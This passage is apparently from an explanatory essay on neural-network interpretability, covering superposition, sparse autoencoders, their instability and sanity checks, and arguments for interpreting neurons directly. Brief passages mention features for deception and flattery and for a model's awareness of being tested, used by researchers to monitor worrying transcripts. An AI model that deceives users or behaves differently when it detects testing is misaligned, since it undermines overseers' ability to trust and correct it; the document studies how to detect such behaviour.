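Ivanitskiy and colleagues analysed this for features that are either on or off, using the same kind of readout as the toy models. When directions are spread out as evenly as possible and there are far more features than the layer's *m* dimensions, two directions overlap by about 1/√*m*. In the worst case, all the overlaps push a readout the wrong way, and the interference from *k* active features adds up to about *k*/√*m*. The readout is therefore reliable for every combination of *k* features only if *k* is below about √*m*/2. In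 a layer with 10,000 dimensions, that would be around 50 active features.

If features switch on at random, positive and negative overlaps largely cancel, and the interference grows only as √(*k*/*m*). Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that the readout then very probably identifies all the active features, as long as *k* is small compared with *m*/log *n*. So if occasional failures are acceptable, a layer's capacity grows almost in proportion to its width.

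The answer also depends on how one reads the features. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Garg and colleagues that a single linear map, with no ReLU, needs a width that grows nearly as fast as *k*² to read every combination accurately. Searching for the smallest set of features that could have produced each input requires only about *k* log(*n*/*k*) dimensions. But that search can take many steps, and a network has only one or a few layers in which to read a feature.

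Computing features is harder than storing them. In 2024 Adler and Shavit showed that, for certain families of yes-or-no tasks, a layer can store the answers to far more tasks than a network of similar width can compute. All these results concern what is possible with well-chosen directions, not how many features any trained model has.

### From visual cortex to sparse autoencoders

Suppose a model's activations are sums of a few directions from a long list. Researchers must then find the list from the activations alone. Two vision scientists worked on nearly the same problem in the 1990s.

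In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tried to explain why the visual cortex has the edge-detecting simple cells that Hubel and Wiesel had found. They described a small patch of an image, *I*, as a sum of patterns φᵢ in different amounts *a*ᵢ:

*I* ≈ Σᵢ *a*ᵢφᵢ

Their program looked for patterns that kept the following cost low, averaged over many patches:

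(squared error of the sum) + λ Σᵢ *S*(*a*ᵢ)

The function *S* penalises activity, and one version they tried was the size of *a*ᵢ. The penalty is smaller for a few strongly active patterns than for many weakly active ones, and λ sets how much the penalty matters compared with accuracy. They trained 192 patterns on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten nature photographs of the American northwest. The program had no information about the brain, but nearly all of its patterns came to resemble the receptive fields of simple cells, each with its own position, angle and scale. In a follow-up paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) examined the case of more patterns than input dimensions, where the patterns have to overlap.

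A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does much the same with a model's activations in place of images. For an activation vector **x**, it computes

*f*ᵢ = ReLU(**e**ᵢ · **x** + *b*ᵢ)

**x̂** = **c** + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ**d**ᵢ

The number *f*ᵢ is the strength of learned feature *i*, **d**ᵢ is its direction, and **x̂** is the SAE's reconstruction of **x**. Training adjusts **e**ᵢ, *b*ᵢ, **c** and **d**ᵢ to reduce the average of

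‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ‖**d**ᵢ‖

The first term measures how far the reconstruction is from the original, and the second penalizes feature activity, which keeps most features at zero for any given token. The penalty includes the length of **d**ᵢ because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making *f*ᵢ tiny and **d**ᵢ very long.

The three directions from before show why the penalty on total activity is needed. Equal amounts of all three cancel out, so one unit each of features 1 and 2 produces the same point as two units each of features 1 and 2 plus one unit of feature 3. Both combinations reconstruct the point perfectly, but the total activity is 2 in the first and 5 in the second, so the penalty favours the first. That is the right choice if the features are sparse, but not if all three really were active.

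Olshausen and Field's 1996 program searched for the best set of strengths for each image, whereas an SAE computes each strength in one step. Bricken and colleagues preferred the one-step method, although it is weaker, partly because it took less computation. They also worried that a stronger method might find features that the model being studied could not itself access.

The other difference is the role of the neurons. In the 1996 model, nerve cells are the sparse code and the image is the mixture they describe, whereas interpretability researchers treat artificial neurons as the mixture. Because of this reversal, which Elhage and colleagues noted, the success of sparse coding as a theory of the visual cortex is not direct evidence that artificial neurons are in superposition.

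### What the dictionaries contained

Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs of several sizes on 8 billion activation vectors and studied one with 4,096 features most closely. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues worked on the same approach independently in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024).

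One of the learned features responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No neuron behaved like this. The feature's direction had sizeable weights on 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activity matched it best responded to a mixture of non-English languages. When the researchers subtracted the feature's contribution, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. They also found a very similar feature, with a correlation of 0.91 to the first, in a second model trained from different random weights.

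They had picked this feature because it was easy to test, so they also compared features and neurons more broadly. One of the researchers scored a sample of 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that the scorer could not guess what the neuron represented. The scorer was a member of the team, but a language model that wrote and tested explanations also did better with the features.

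When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the MLP's activations, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP normally provides. An SAE with 131,072 features raised this to 94.5%. In a model with scrambled weights, most of the interpretable features the method found responded to single tokens, so features like the Arabic one seem to depend on what the original model had learned.

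Many people doubted that the method would scale from a one-layer model to a far stronger commercial one. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues tried it in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) on Claude 3 Sonnet, which was Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model at the time. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token.

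Many of the features were abstract. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both images and text, although the team had trained the SAEs only on text. Others responded to the same idea in several languages, or to both insecure code and discussions of it. Strengthening a feature changed the model's output in ways that fitted the feature's label. Templeton and colleagues also found features for deception and flattery, but warned against reading much into them, since a model has to represent lying to understand a story about a liar.

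The SAEs in the same experiment left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, which left around 12 million in use. Templeton and colleagues said they had no rigorous way to check whether the features captured what the model was computing.

The two papers made SAEs the field's main tool for a time. Researchers went on to build transcoders, which imitate what a layer computes and so let researchers trace how features in one layer produce features in the next. Others found that some properties lie along curves or take up several dimensions instead of having a single direction each. Doubts also grew about whether learned features are parts of the model at all.

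### Is superposition a distributed account?

Superposition clearly resembles distributed accounts of the brain. But Olah (2023) argues that people who call a code "distributed" may mean quite different things. His informal note, *Distributed Representations*, borrows an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe.

Suppose a network has to represent four shapes in four colours, which makes 16 coloured shapes. A purely local code has 16 neurons, one for each coloured shape. A second code has eight neurons, four for the shapes and four for the colours, and a green square activates the neuron for green and the neuron for square. A third code has four neurons and gives each coloured shape its own pattern of on and off, which is possible because four neurons have 2⁴ = 16 patterns.

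Olah argues that the second and third codes use different strategies, and don't just differ in how distributed they are. The eight-neuron code uses composition, combining neurons that each have a clear meaning. The four-neuron code uses superposition. Its neurons mean nothing by themselves, a later neuron can't detect most of the colours with a weighted sum, and the code fails if two shapes appear at once.

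Both strategies draw on the same limited set of patterns. A group of 20 on-off neurons has 2²⁰ patterns, or just over a million. If features can occur in any combination, each combination needs its own pattern, so the group can represent only 20 features. It can represent about a million if no two features occur together, and 1,447 if at most two can occur together. (These figures only count patterns, and a network might need more neurons to read the features back.) Sparsity allows a network to use both strategies, because many combinations never occur, which leaves their patterns free for other features.

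Thorpe's fourth code mixes the two. Green activates neurons A and B, and a square activates D and E. The neurons are polysemantic because each responds to several colours or several shapes, but green still has a direction of its own, A + B. Researchers who accept the superposition hypothesis think language models do something like this on a much larger scale.

The central claim of localization still holds for a code like this, except that the identifiable parts are directions instead of neurons. The surgeon in Lettvin's joke needed cells that represented the patient's mother and nothing else, and a superposed code has no such cells. If one removes the second neuron from the example with three directions, features 2 and 3 both become (−0.5, 0), and one can no longer tell them apart. But when feature 2 is active alone, one can instead subtract exactly its contribution, and when it is inactive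 there is nothing to subtract. Bricken and colleagues did roughly this with the Arabic feature. When several features are active, the subtraction is less exact because interference distorts the estimate of how much to subtract.

Superposition can still reasonably be called a distributed account. At the level of neurons it fits the definition exactly, because each feature depends on many neurons and each neuron serves many features. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) trace the idea to research on distributed representations in the 1980s and to a 1990 definition by Paul Smolensky, in which the representation of several things together is the sum of their separate representations. When they tested this on an image network, the vectors for an elephant and a pink ball added up to roughly the vector for a picture of both. Losing a few random neurons should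 also weaken many features slightly and abolish none, much as Lashley would have expected. And a neuron is part of the network however it is interpreted, whereas a direction matters only if later layers use it.

Both descriptions are accurate, one for neurons and the other for directions. For interpretability, whether a model's states are combinations of shared features matters more than which description we use. A model with 1,000 features that can each be on or off has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, but researchers could understand them by studying the 1,000 features, even if every feature were spread over every neuron. If each state had its own unrelated pattern, they would have to study the states one at a time, and any dictionary of features would be too long to help.

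## Are learned features real parts of the network?

A dictionary of features saves researchers work only if its entries are the units that the model combines. An SAE is trained to return a list of directions, so it will return one whether or not the model has such units. To test whether the features come from the model or the method, researchers change something that shouldn't matter, such as the dictionary size or the random seed, and check whether the same features come back. They also try the method on untrained networks.

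### Bigger dictionaries

When Bricken and colleagues enlarged their dictionary, a single feature for base64 (a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits) became three. One responded mainly to the letters in such strings and another to the digits. The third, unexpectedly, responded to strings that encode ordinary text. Researchers call this feature splitting. Here the split revealed something about the model, but it also raised the question of which dictionary has the right number of features.

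*A is for Absorption* (2024) uses the first letters of words to measure splitting in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. A classifier has to recognise words that begin with L from one learned feature, then from two, and so on. If adding a second feature sharply improves the classifier's performance, the SAE has divided the property between the two features. This happened for L but not for N, and splitting was more common in sparser SAEs.

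The same work describes a less obvious problem, called absorption. A feature for words that begin with L might fire on *lake* and *letter* but not on *lion*, because a separate feature for *lion* has absorbed that case. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the model represents *lion* as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "begins with L" and one for the animal. An SAE that uses both features has a total activity of 2. An SAE with a single *lion* feature pointing halfway between the two directions has a total activity of √2, about 1.41, and reconstructs the word equally well. Training therefore favours the second solution, even though the model in this example uses the first.

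A researcher who tried the L feature on a few words would probably not notice the gap. A similar gap in a feature for deception would matter much more. Wider and sparser SAEs have higher rates of absorption, so a more detailed dictionary tends to make the problem worse.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) tested whether any SAE dictionary could be both complete and made of indivisible parts. One test moved features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some could replace features the smaller SAE already had, but others improved its reconstructions, so the smaller dictionary had been incomplete. The other test trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. Many features of the larger SAE turned out to be combinations of features from a smaller one, so the larger dictionary was not made of indivisible parts. For example, a feature for Paris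 might combine "France" and "capital city".

### Different random seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, with the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired the features of one SAE with those of the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. Each feature has one direction that the SAE uses to detect it and another that the SAE uses to rebuild the activations. Paulo and Belrose counted a pair as shared if the two features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both kinds of direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

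Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same layer of Pythia, changing just the random seed, and found that two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. On a layer of the larger Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per SAE, 30% were shared. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

Some of these unshared features were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the closest match in the other SAE fired on single characters inside longer words. Any single dictionary therefore misses some interpretable features that another run would find. The SAEs' features overlapped more after longer training, and also with an older design that penalises total activity. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, which is evidence against the idea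 that a big enough dictionary will converge on the true list of features.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, though most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. The average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but these SAEs had fewer features, and the matching rule compared only the directions used to rebuild the activations.

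The unstable features fired less than half as often as the stable ones, and their labels more often mentioned fragments of words or punctuation. Removing them did little harm to the SAE's reconstructions or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them to make up for their rarity. So most of what an SAE captures about the model comes from features that would appear again in another training run.

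Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features, taken together, occupy much the same region of the activation space in every SAE. Two SAEs may find the same region and divide it up differently, just as two people can describe positions on the same map with different pairs of axes, say north and east or north-east and south-east. But the region's effective dimension is about 60% of that of the whole space, so some overlap between SAEs is unsurprising. The result would be more impressive if the region had far fewer dimensions.

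### When the unit is a curve

If a property takes up a region with no natural axes, asking which single direction represents it may be a mistake. The clearest example comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, October 2025), which studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line in text with a fixed line width. The model has to count the characters already in the current line, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and judge whether the next word will fit.

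The researchers found that the character count lies along a curve that bends through a space of about six dimensions. As the count rises, the activation moves along the curve. A simplified version with two dimensions shows why no single direction can be the unit. Let the count *c* correspond to the point

(cos θ, sin θ), where the angle θ grows in proportion to *c*

Projecting this point onto any fixed direction at angle φ gives cos(θ − φ). The result is highest at one count and falls off on both sides, like the firing of Georgopoulos's motor cortex cells around their preferred directions. Determining the count requires two such projections.

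A curve also makes it easy to compare two numbers. If the model places the line width on a matching curve at angle θ′, the dot product of the two points is cos(θ − θ′), which is largest when the count and the width are equal. Attention heads compare vectors through dot products. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that rotate one curve relative to the other, so that the dot product is largest when the count is slightly less than the width. Several heads do this with different offsets, and together they estimate how much room is left on the line.

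An SAE trained on this layer did find features for the count, each active over a limited range that overlapped with its neighbours' ranges. Gurnee and colleagues compared them to place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. They regard the features and the curve as valid descriptions of the same thing, with each feature covering part of the curve. But describing the computation feature by feature requires a long list of interactions between features, whereas the geometric description is a rotation.

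This is one explanation for splitting and seed dependence, because a larger dictionary can always cut a curve into shorter pieces, and two SAEs can cut it in different places. No piece is more plausibly the model's own unit than any other. The model's representation of the count is still real and can still be located, so the finding is stronger evidence against treating single directions as the unit than against localization. It doesn't show how many other properties are represented by curves. There is no obvious reason for a model to use a curve for something that is simply present or absent, such as Arabic script.

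### Accurate reconstructions and random networks

Researchers have often judged SAEs by how well they reconstruct a model's activations. The error can be large, and part of it affects the model's predictions. In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced the original activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

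Even an accurate reconstruction is weak evidence that the features are right. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were common and others very rare, as in real text. All four SAE designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all among the most common. When every feature was equally common, one design recovered 99.9% of them, while another recovered only 3 of the 3,200 but still explained about 67% of the variance.

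The other usual test is whether people or language models can make sense of the features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this test to networks that had learned nothing. They took Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the weights with random numbers, and trained SAEs on the result. A language model then wrote a description of each sampled feature and used it to judge where the feature fires. In many cases, especially in the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. The descriptions failed only in a control that gave each word a new random input every time it occurred.

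The likely reason is that text is sparse. Any particular word is absent from most sentences, and even a random network passes on some trace of which word it received. The SAE can find that trace, and "fires on the word *serendipitous*" is then an excellent description of the resulting feature. Heap and colleagues also found a difference that the scores did not capture. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract, while in random models they stayed tied to one or a few words. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responds to pictures as well as text is therefore much better evidence of learning than a high average score.

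Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the model. In one version, the feature directions stayed at their random starting values throughout training. In another, training could not alter the patterns that activate each feature, apart from a threshold. In a third, the directions could move, but only while keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with where they began. These restricted SAEs came close to ordinary ones on Gemma and Llama models:

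| Test | Restricted SAEs | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's knowledge | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third restriction still leaves plenty of room for learning, because a unit vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 in any direction perpendicular to that starting point. But if an SAE that was mostly not free to learn its features scores nearly as well on these tests as one that was, a good score can't establish that the features belong to the model.

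### The dead salmon

Neuroscientists learned a similar lesson in 2009, when Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found voxels in the salmon's brain whose signal rose and fell with the photographs. A scan has thousands of voxels, and if each has a one in a thousand chance of a false alarm, 10,000 voxels will produce about ten false alarms. The researchers deliberately left out the usual correction for this because many published studies had left it out too.

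*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the dead salmon experiment as a model for testing interpretability methods. Researchers run the full analysis on a system known to lack a mechanism and check whether the analysis still finds it. Heap and colleagues' random transformers are an example of such a system.

The paper also mentions reverse inference, a problem in brain imaging that Russell Poldrack described in 2006. Researchers would see an area active during a task and conclude that the task involved, say, fear, because earlier studies had found that area active when people were afraid. Suppose the area is active in 80% of tasks that involve fear and 40% of those that don't, and one task in ten involves fear. Then only about 18% of the tasks that activate the area involve fear (0.08 out of 0.08 + 0.36).

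Researchers can make the same mistake with feature labels. A researcher looks at the texts that activate a feature most, labels the feature "deception", and later takes its activity as a sign that the model is deceiving someone. As Templeton and colleagues warned, the feature may also fire when the model reads about a liar. That inference depends on how often the property is present when the feature fires. Bricken and colleagues measured this for their Arabic feature, but few labels come with such a figure, and it is hardest to obtain for rare behaviours such as deception.

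*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, like the effect of a drug in a trial. They should state which behaviour they are explaining, what kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure error. They should then report their uncertainty and compare the result with explicit alternatives. If the alternative is a random network, they can apply the same method to *B* randomised copies of the model and compute

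*p* = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real model) / (*B* + 1)

A small *p* means that random networks rarely do as well. The paper runs this test on BERT, an older language model, using 100 randomised copies and classifiers that predict from activations whether a film review is positive. The classifiers beat guessing at every layer of the trained model, but they did not at any layer do significantly better than classifiers trained on the randomised copies. A second experiment looked inside a small Pythia model for the latitude and longitude of places. Much of that information was already in the vectors for the place names, before any layer had processed them, though the final layers held significantly more than those of the random networks.

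Interpretability researchers can easily make a hundred scrambled copies of a model to compare with the original, which nobody can do with a brain. But doing better on the original than on the scrambled copies is a weak test of a method, because a method could pass it and still return one of several explanations that fit equally well.

### Two explanations for one behaviour

In statistics, something is identifiable if enough data of the available kind would single out one answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a tiny network in which an explanation is not identifiable. The input is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1, so the network as a whole copies its input.

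Which units explain this? One might keep A and switch B off, and the output would still always match the input. The same is true of keeping B and switching A off. "A does it" and "B does it" are incompatible explanations that fit the behaviour perfectly, and so does "both do it". Preferring the simplest explanation rules out only the last, which happens to be the correct one. More data of the same kind won't help either. One has to ask a different question, such as what happens when the input is 0 and someone forces one of the units to 1:

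| | Ordinary inputs | A forced to 1 | B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real network | output matches input | 1 | 1 |
| "A does it" | output matches input | 1 | 0 |
| "B does it" | output matches input | 0 | 1 |
| "Both do it" | output matches input | 1 | 1 |

It is obvious which intervention to try in this example, but not in slightly larger networks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to check every possible circuit, and 85 of them reproduced its behaviour perfectly. The researchers then wrote two algorithms for XOR and looked for parts of the network that matched the algorithms' steps, even when they swapped in values from other inputs. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 perfect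 ways to map them onto neurons.

Dictionaries have the same problem. *Methodological disaster zone*, annotated song lyrics posted in June 2026 by a co-creator of the AxBench benchmark, points out that an SAE could put a concept in one feature or split it among several without changing the total activity, so the usual penalty would not distinguish the two. Mathematicians have proved that sparse dictionaries are unique under certain conditions, but real models are unlikely to meet them.

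### Are they useful anyway?

One response is to ask what features are useful for, rather than whether they are the model's true units. Paulo and Belrose recommend this, and Leask suggests choosing the dictionary size to suit the task. Usefulness is easier to test, but SAEs did poorly in the first large tests.

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported trying to use SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' requests. The team hoped that a classifier built on a few interpretable features would handle unfamiliar kinds of request better than one trained directly on the model's activations, but it did worse. The direct classifiers were simple, took little compute and were very accurate. Training new SAEs on chat data narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, though it kept them as one tool among others.

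Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) had published a broader comparison, *AxBench*, two months earlier. They tested 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models, taking the concepts from labels that a language model had written for the SAEs' own features. In the steering test, each method had to make the model bring a concept into its answers. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency, and a zero on any of them made the overall score zero. In the detection test, each method had to recognise texts that contained the concept. The detection score is the chance that the method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

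| Method | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | – |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

Difference in means is among the simplest of these methods. It averages the activations for texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. It beat the SAEs on both tests.

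The last two rows show that bad labels caused most of the failure in detection. When Wu and colleagues used examples to pick the best feature for each concept, the SAEs nearly caught up. This only partly defends the SAEs, because a classifier that just counted words scored 0.914, and better selection did not improve steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the steering result was also unfair. They labelled features by matching them to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. On several forums, SAE steering then did about as well as Wu and colleagues' figure for LoRA. It still fell short of prompting, which Jørgensen and Hansen consider a hard standard because developers train these models to follow prompts. They had kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, so their result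 shows that some learned features can steer the model's behaviour well, but not that a dictionary will contain such a feature for any given concept.

A more basic defence of SAEs is that they can find concepts nobody thought to look for, while all the methods that beat them require someone to name the concept first. *Methodological disaster zone* doubts this too, because a dictionary has a fixed size and nothing guarantees that it will contain the most important concepts. It estimates that retraining the Gemma Scope collection would cost more than $200,000 in computing alone. But it also describes the field's loss of interest in SAEs after March 2025 as an overreaction, as abrupt as the earlier enthusiasm.

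Anthropic still uses SAEs largely to search for the unexpected. According to its *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers start from transcripts in which a model did something worrying and look at which features were active. These have included features for distress and for the model's awareness that someone is testing it. The researchers can then use such features to monitor other transcripts or trace how the behaviour came about.

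One practical problem is that even a short transcript can produce thousands of feature activations, many of them about syntax. Anthropic therefore tried averaging the activations over each turn of a conversation and training an SAE on the averages. In one test, a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The most active features of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the top feature of the new SAE concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judged the new features the better description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it had to use the features to pick the right turn from ten, it succeeded only 74% of the time with the new ones, compared with 95% with the ordinary ones.

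For this kind of search, a feature only has to lead a researcher to something that other methods can confirm, and it doesn't matter much if another random seed would have produced a different feature. Proving that a model has no feature for deceiving its users would require a complete dictionary, which no SAE has provided.

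## Were neurons abandoned too early?

A model's neurons form a complete list, unlike a dictionary. Every feature an MLP layer computes passes through them, and any two researchers who study the same model will find the same neurons. Researchers turned to dictionaries because they thought neurons could not be interpreted, but in late 2026 several groups argued that most of them can be.

### Two famous examples

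Much of the original case against neurons came from the image network InceptionV1. The best-known example was a neuron that responded to both cats and the fronts of cars. The other was the original example of superposition, a circuit that Olah and Nick Cammarata found in 2019 and published in *Zoom In*. A neuron in one layer responded to cars, and in the next layer its signal seemed to spread over several neurons that responded to dogs. The team thought the network had stored "car" in the joint activity of the dog neurons and that a later layer would recover it.

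Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of a possible 14 for interpretability. In the same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started used one language model to describe the neurons of another, then checked how well the descriptions predicted the neurons' activity. Even by the project's most generous measure, only about 1.7% of the neurons counted as interpretable.

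A low score could mean that a neuron had no clear meaning, or that the tools were too weak to find its meaning. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that weak tools and badly designed networks had misled the field, himself included. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

The Chinese technology reporter 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, describes how Nick Cammarata's team re-examined the cat-and-car neuron. Earlier researchers had relied on an algorithm that generates an image to activate a neuron as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training photographs included many cats and dogs, so the algorithm tended to add whiskers and fur whether or not the neuron responded to them. Cammarata's team kept the algorithm closer to the activations that real photographs produce, and also looked for images that lowered the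 neuron's activation. They concluded that the neuron responds to V shapes. It fires for the pointed face of a fox, for flames and for the spray of a fireboat, while balls, wheels and round faces lower its activation.

The "dog" neurons turned out to respond to anything symmetrical that faces the camera. Many photographs of dogs fit that description, and so do some of cars. If "car" were stored across these neurons, some later neuron should recover it from their combined activity, but Cammarata found none that does. He also knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

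This undermines the two examples that did most to persuade people, but it doesn't show that InceptionV1 has no muddled neurons. Cammarata agrees that its late layers are messy, and blames the architecture. When he used a more modern design with the same amount of data and about the same number of parameters, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. But in AlexNet, an older image classifier from 2012, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that the directions along which activations vary most were easier to interpret than neurons and gave a more complete account of the network. That fits Cammarata's view of old architectures, but it also means that being part of a network's structure isn't enough to make neurons easy to interpret.

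高 reports that Cammarata also tried to force a network into superposition by shrinking one of InceptionV1's early layers from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. Each of the ten neurons was readable and covered a broader category. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. If networks mix unrelated features when they run out of room, these ten neurons should have been hard to interpret.

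An early layer may be the wrong place for this test. In the toy models of 2022, superposition appeared only when features were rare, but curves appear in nearly every photograph. A harder test would use a late layer that has to recognise many uncommon objects. Cammarata's modern networks, which he trained at sizes that differed by a factor of 300, come closer to that. For example, he found that the small networks had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for each kind.

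### Circuits made of neurons

The case for neurons in language models began in November 2025 with work from the research organisation Transluce. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits need more neurons than SAE features. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentence openings such as "The athlete that the managers…", which it should continue with *like* rather than *likes*, and looked for the smallest set of neurons that could produce the correct verb form.

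They measured how strongly the model prefers the right verb form to the wrong one, which can be written *m*. To test a circuit, they left its neurons alone, set all the others to their average activity and computed

faithfulness = (*m* with only the circuit working − *m* with nothing working) / (*m* for the whole model − *m* with nothing working)

If the right form scores 4 points above the wrong one in the whole model, 3.6 points above it in the circuit alone and 0 points above it with everything averaged out, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9. They also averaged out only the circuit. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the same ratio should then fall to 0.

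A circuit of about 200 neurons, out of roughly 459,000 in the model, came close to a perfect score on both tests. Circuits of SAE features did no better at the same size.

Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because researchers tested the MLP's output instead of its neurons' activations. The output is a vector in the residual stream, so it has no natural axes. Switching to the neurons' activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating each neuron's effect closed the rest of the gap with SAEs.

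Arora and Wu also tried a task with an intermediate step, in which the model must name the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small sets of neurons that handled particular steps, such as getting from the city to the state, and could change the model's answer by changing those neurons' activity.

These results show that neurons can form compact circuits without the reconstruction error that an SAE introduces. But a neuron that matters for verb agreement might do several other things in other sentences, and a test on verb agreement would not reveal them.

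### One job per pole

Cammarata makes the broader claim that most neurons have one main job wherever they fire. More exactly, he makes it about *poles*. In many current language models, a neuron reads the residual stream **x** in two ways and multiplies the results:

*a* = SiLU(**g** · **x**) × (**u** · **x**)

SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU, and the part that contains it acts as a gate. When **g** · **x** is well below zero, the gate is nearly shut and the neuron does very little. When the gate is open, the activation *a* has the same sign as **u** · **x**. Since *a* scales the neuron's fixed output vector, **w**, positive and negative activations push the stream in opposite directions, and these two signs are the neuron's poles.

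In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

Counting poles makes sense because a neuron's positive and negative activations have opposite effects and cannot occur together. But it is more lenient than counting neurons. A neuron with unrelated jobs at its two poles passes twice, although a researcher in 2023 might have called it polysemantic. If 90% of poles have one job, and a neuron's two poles pass or fail independently, only 81% of neurons have one job at each pole.

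Cammarata calls the source of most remaining offshoots *recursive generalization*. During training, a neuron starts responding to things related to what it already responds to, and then to things related to those. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would probably call the neuron polysemantic. On the superposition account, the network puts features together because they rarely occur together, so a researcher can learn almost nothing about one of a neuron's features from the others. If Cammarata is right, intermediate steps should connect them, as "diy" connects "iy" to "do it yourself".

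But people are good at finding such paths afterwards. In 高's example, a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers comes to respond to other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli. People can link almost any two things in four or five steps. Watching the branches appear during training, as Cammarata has done, is much better evidence than a story about the finished neuron. Another test would be to show judges pairs of things that activate the same neuron, mixed with pairs drawn from different neurons. If the judges could not tell which pairs shared a neuron, recursive generalization would explain very little.

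### How weak is too weak?

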